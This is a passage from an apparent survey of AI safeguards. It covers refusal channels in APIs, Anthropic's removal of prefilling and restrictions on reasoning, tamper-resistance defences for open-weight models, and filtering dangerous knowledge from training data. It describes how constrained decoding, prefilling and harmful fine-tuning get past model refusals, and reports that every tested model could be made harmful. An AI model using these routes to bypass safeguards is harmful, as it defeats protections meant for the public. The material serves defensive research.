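| Llama 3 8B: harmful, free output | 54.5% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3 8B: harmful, constrained | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3 8B: coding tasks solved | 53.7% | 45.2% | 46.9% |

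Training on refusals alone made Qwen2.5-Coder much safer when its output was unconstrained, but barely safer under constrained decoding. CodeShield worked in both cases. Zhang and colleagues call its effect on coding ability acceptable, but Llama 3's coding score fell by about an eighth. The harmless programs in CodeShield's training data probably didn't cause the drop, since refusal training without them lowered the score slightly more.

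The researchers also tested CodeShield against an automated opponent that could revise the constraint up to ten times. The share of harmful responses rose from 3–10% to 4–13%, depending on the model and test. These figures may understate the risk, because the researchers counted only the response from the final round, while a real attacker could keep the best response from any round. The AI judge also disagreed with human reviewers on 13 of 100 sampled responses, so the small differences in the table mean little.

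CodeShield has a drawback for legitimate users that these tests did not measure. If the model mistakes a harmless request for a malicious one, the user may receive an unrelated program with no explanation, and other software might run it.

### A separate place for the refusal

A provider that runs the decoder can avoid this problem by returning refusals outside the required format. In OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature, the model can still refuse an unsafe request, and the API returns the refusal as a separate value that the customer's software can detect. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* gives an example in which a model reads an email and fills in fields for a name, an address, a subscription plan and whether the sender asked for a demonstration. None of these fields is meant for a refusal, so without a separate refusal value, an apology in the name field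 could end up in a customer database.

Anthropic's classifiers also signal refusals separately from the model's text. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a request that a classifier declines produces a normal response rather than an error, with "refusal" as the stop reason and a label for the policy area. *Handle streaming refusals* describes the same signal for answers that a classifier stops midway, starting with the Claude 4 models. Customers can then send the request to another model.

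Such a channel helps only if the model or a classifier decides to refuse. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 was among the affected models, so providing a channel for refusals does not ensure that the model uses it under every kind of constraint.

### What providers let customers control

Providers can also limit customers' control over the decoder, which has taken several forms. Some APIs accept token biases, which are numbers added to the scores of chosen tokens, and a large negative bias works as a ban. With prefilling, the customer writes the start of the answer and the model continues from there. Structured outputs fix the format of the whole answer but leave the model to choose the content.

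Anthropic has moved from prefilling to structured outputs. In 2025, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling as a way to skip introductions, enforce a data format or keep a character consistent in role play. That November, *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* announced a public beta of a feature that makes answers match a customer's data format or tool definitions. The feature became generally available in February 2026, and Anthropic then dropped prefilling from the Claude 4.6 models. According to Anthropic's current API reference, models without prefilling return an error if a request ends with a partial answer.

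Anthropic's removal of prefilling matters for safety, whatever the reasons for it. Qi and colleagues found that refusals in older open models often depended on the first few words of the response, which prefilling lets the user choose. Removing it from a hosted service blocks this way around refusals without any retraining. Honest customers also lose a useful tool, although structured outputs replace much of what they used it for.

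Anthropic later restricted changes to the conversation before the answer. Claude's API returns the model's reasoning to customers in encrypted form, and they send it back with each new message so that the model can continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that the API now returns an error if a customer has changed the earlier messages, instructions or tools that produced this reasoning. The rule covers all API accounts using Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse among new accounts.

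The restriction is meant to hinder distillation. Anthropic warns that a model trained on Claude's output can inherit Claude's abilities without its safeguards. Distillation can move some of a hosted model's abilities into weights another party controls. The restriction also affects legitimate software that shortens or rewrites long conversations. Developers can have the API drop the affected reasoning instead of returning an error, but the model can't see the dropped reasoning and may use many more tokens.

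### Why safeguards disappear from a downloaded model

All these limits depend on the provider running the model. Decoder rules and classifiers are separate software, so someone with the weights can leave them out. Clifford notes that the same is often true of hidden instructions and rejection sampling.

A user who has the weights also has the model's learned refusals, but further training can erase them. RLHF leaves most of the model's knowledge intact, so the new training only has to change whether the model uses it. Even users with no bad intentions can weaken refusals by training the model on harmless data.

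Developers have therefore tried training the finished model so that its safeguards survive further training, and keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

### Training a model to resist retraining

A method called TAR rehearses the attack. During safety training, it simulates an attacker's further training and measures how harmful the model has become. It then looks for starting weights that minimise

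harm after the simulated attack + λ × loss of ordinary ability

where λ sets how much ability counts. Another method, circuit breaking, works on the model's internal activations. It keeps them unchanged for harmless text and pushes them in an unrelated direction for harmful text, so that the model can't process that text normally.

Researchers who introduce such defences often report that they withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, but independent testers have usually broken them within several hundred. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) built a common test to settle such disagreements. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences, and searched for the most effective settings for each. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. An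 attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This condition matters because crude retraining can produce a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to be much help.

Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. The TAR defence lowered the highest harmfulness score for Llama 3 8B by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score before any attack from about 0.45 to about 0.18. Of that drop, 0.08 came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama models to below 0.1 and still left the models highly harmful after an attack. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as those with 8 billion.

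The defences did better when the attack was weak. When the attack was a short run of training on mostly harmless data, a carefully tuned version of a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of Llama 3 8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. Another defence, CRL, somewhat reduced the damage from retraining on harmless data. These methods may be useful against accidents, or for companies that let customers train a hosted model and can limit how they do it. They offer little protection once someone has the weights and can keep trying.

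### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Hossain and colleagues tested whether models keep refusing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to build models that lack the knowledge to help. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats.

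The researchers' filter had two stages. Software first searched each document for terms from a list, which another model had compiled from about 24,000 relevant scientific documents. Over 90% of documents passed. A small classifier then checked the rest and selected which to remove, so that a textbook chapter would not be removed merely for mentioning pathogens. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final one.

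The filtered models did much worse on questions about potentially dangerous biology, with no observed loss on unrelated subjects. Their ignorance withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training withstood. Further training on harmless text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the missing knowledge.

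O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training for someone who already has the equipment and skill. They expect good data to be harder to get. The biology questions and documents used in the experiment belong to a larger collection of datasets and tests, which its creators said cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material should require rarer expertise.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. Filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied information together. The researchers point out that a person who can find the passage may not need the model. On a hosted service, this weakness could be an advantage, because a provider could give vetted scientists a model connected to a restricted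 library and give everyone else the same model without it.

Filtering training data is also better at removing knowledge than at changing behaviour. Removing toxic text has not reliably made models harder to provoke into toxic replies, perhaps because rudeness and obedience don't depend on rare facts. Filtering could probably do little about scams either, since any model that can write a persuasive business email has most of the necessary skill.

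### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents from training data discards harmless text and misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the field closest to medicine. A classifier used the text on both sides of each token to identify medical ones, since "virus" may be a term from medicine or computer security, and they replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

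At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For a document-filtered model, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams. Compared with a model trained without filtering, it did slightly worse on biology and no worse on other subjects.

Filtering a subject out of a model's training data can make it easier to train the model to refuse questions about that subject. After the same refusal training, the model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal training only has to teach a filtered model to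 distinguish unfamiliar material from familiar material. If so, filtering would not help a model distinguish one forbidden subject from another, and their further tests support this.

### How long the ignorance lasts

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) later cast doubt on these results in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They retested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or even reverse depending on how the weights represented the model's computation, even when its answers stayed the same.

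Rosati and colleagues give a mathematical explanation. Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function and so contain the same information about a subject, but further training can change some sets faster than others. A guarantee based only on missing information would have to hold even for the set that changes fastest. They also construct a simple model that has no information about a task and still learns it in one training step.

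They conclude that, when they allow for this, filtering may add little or no resistance. That goes further than their evidence, which comes from three runs per setting of fewer than 300 updates each, compared with up to 10,000 in the original study. The retest does not contradict the finding that a filtered model initially lacks the filtered knowledge, but it means that a developer can't cite the filtering as proof that the model will be slow to learn it.

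In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) try to slow relearning by adding active suppression to filtering. Every 50 steps of ordinary training, their method takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as the stand-in. The table compares models with about 1 billion parameters. It shows how much medical text each had to be retrained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, and how much worse each was at predicting correct answers before this retraining. The RMU method scrambles a finished model's handling of the unwanted subject.

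| | Retraining needed (tokens) | Added error: medicine | Added error: biology | Added error: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

At 113 million parameters, DETER required about 3 times as much retraining as document filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size to about 20 times. DETER somewhat reduced the model's general ability. It also reduced the model's ability in biology more than document filtering did, but less than the other two methods did.

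The barrier is still low in absolute terms. These models learned from about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 20 billion tokens, so 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the original training data. But a model that predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered one may have learned less medicine, since it could pick up the style of research papers before the facts. On medical questions, DETER's model did worse than the document-filtered one even after much longer retraining, though by then it did no worse than the token-filtered one. Rosati and colleagues' objection may apply here too, because the measure depends on how quickly a particular set of weights learns.

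Filtering in practice is often less targeted than in these experiments. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies that mentioned filtering their data did not say precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from a new model's training data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work. Developers who want such a filter have to choose it before training, because adding one later means retraining the model.
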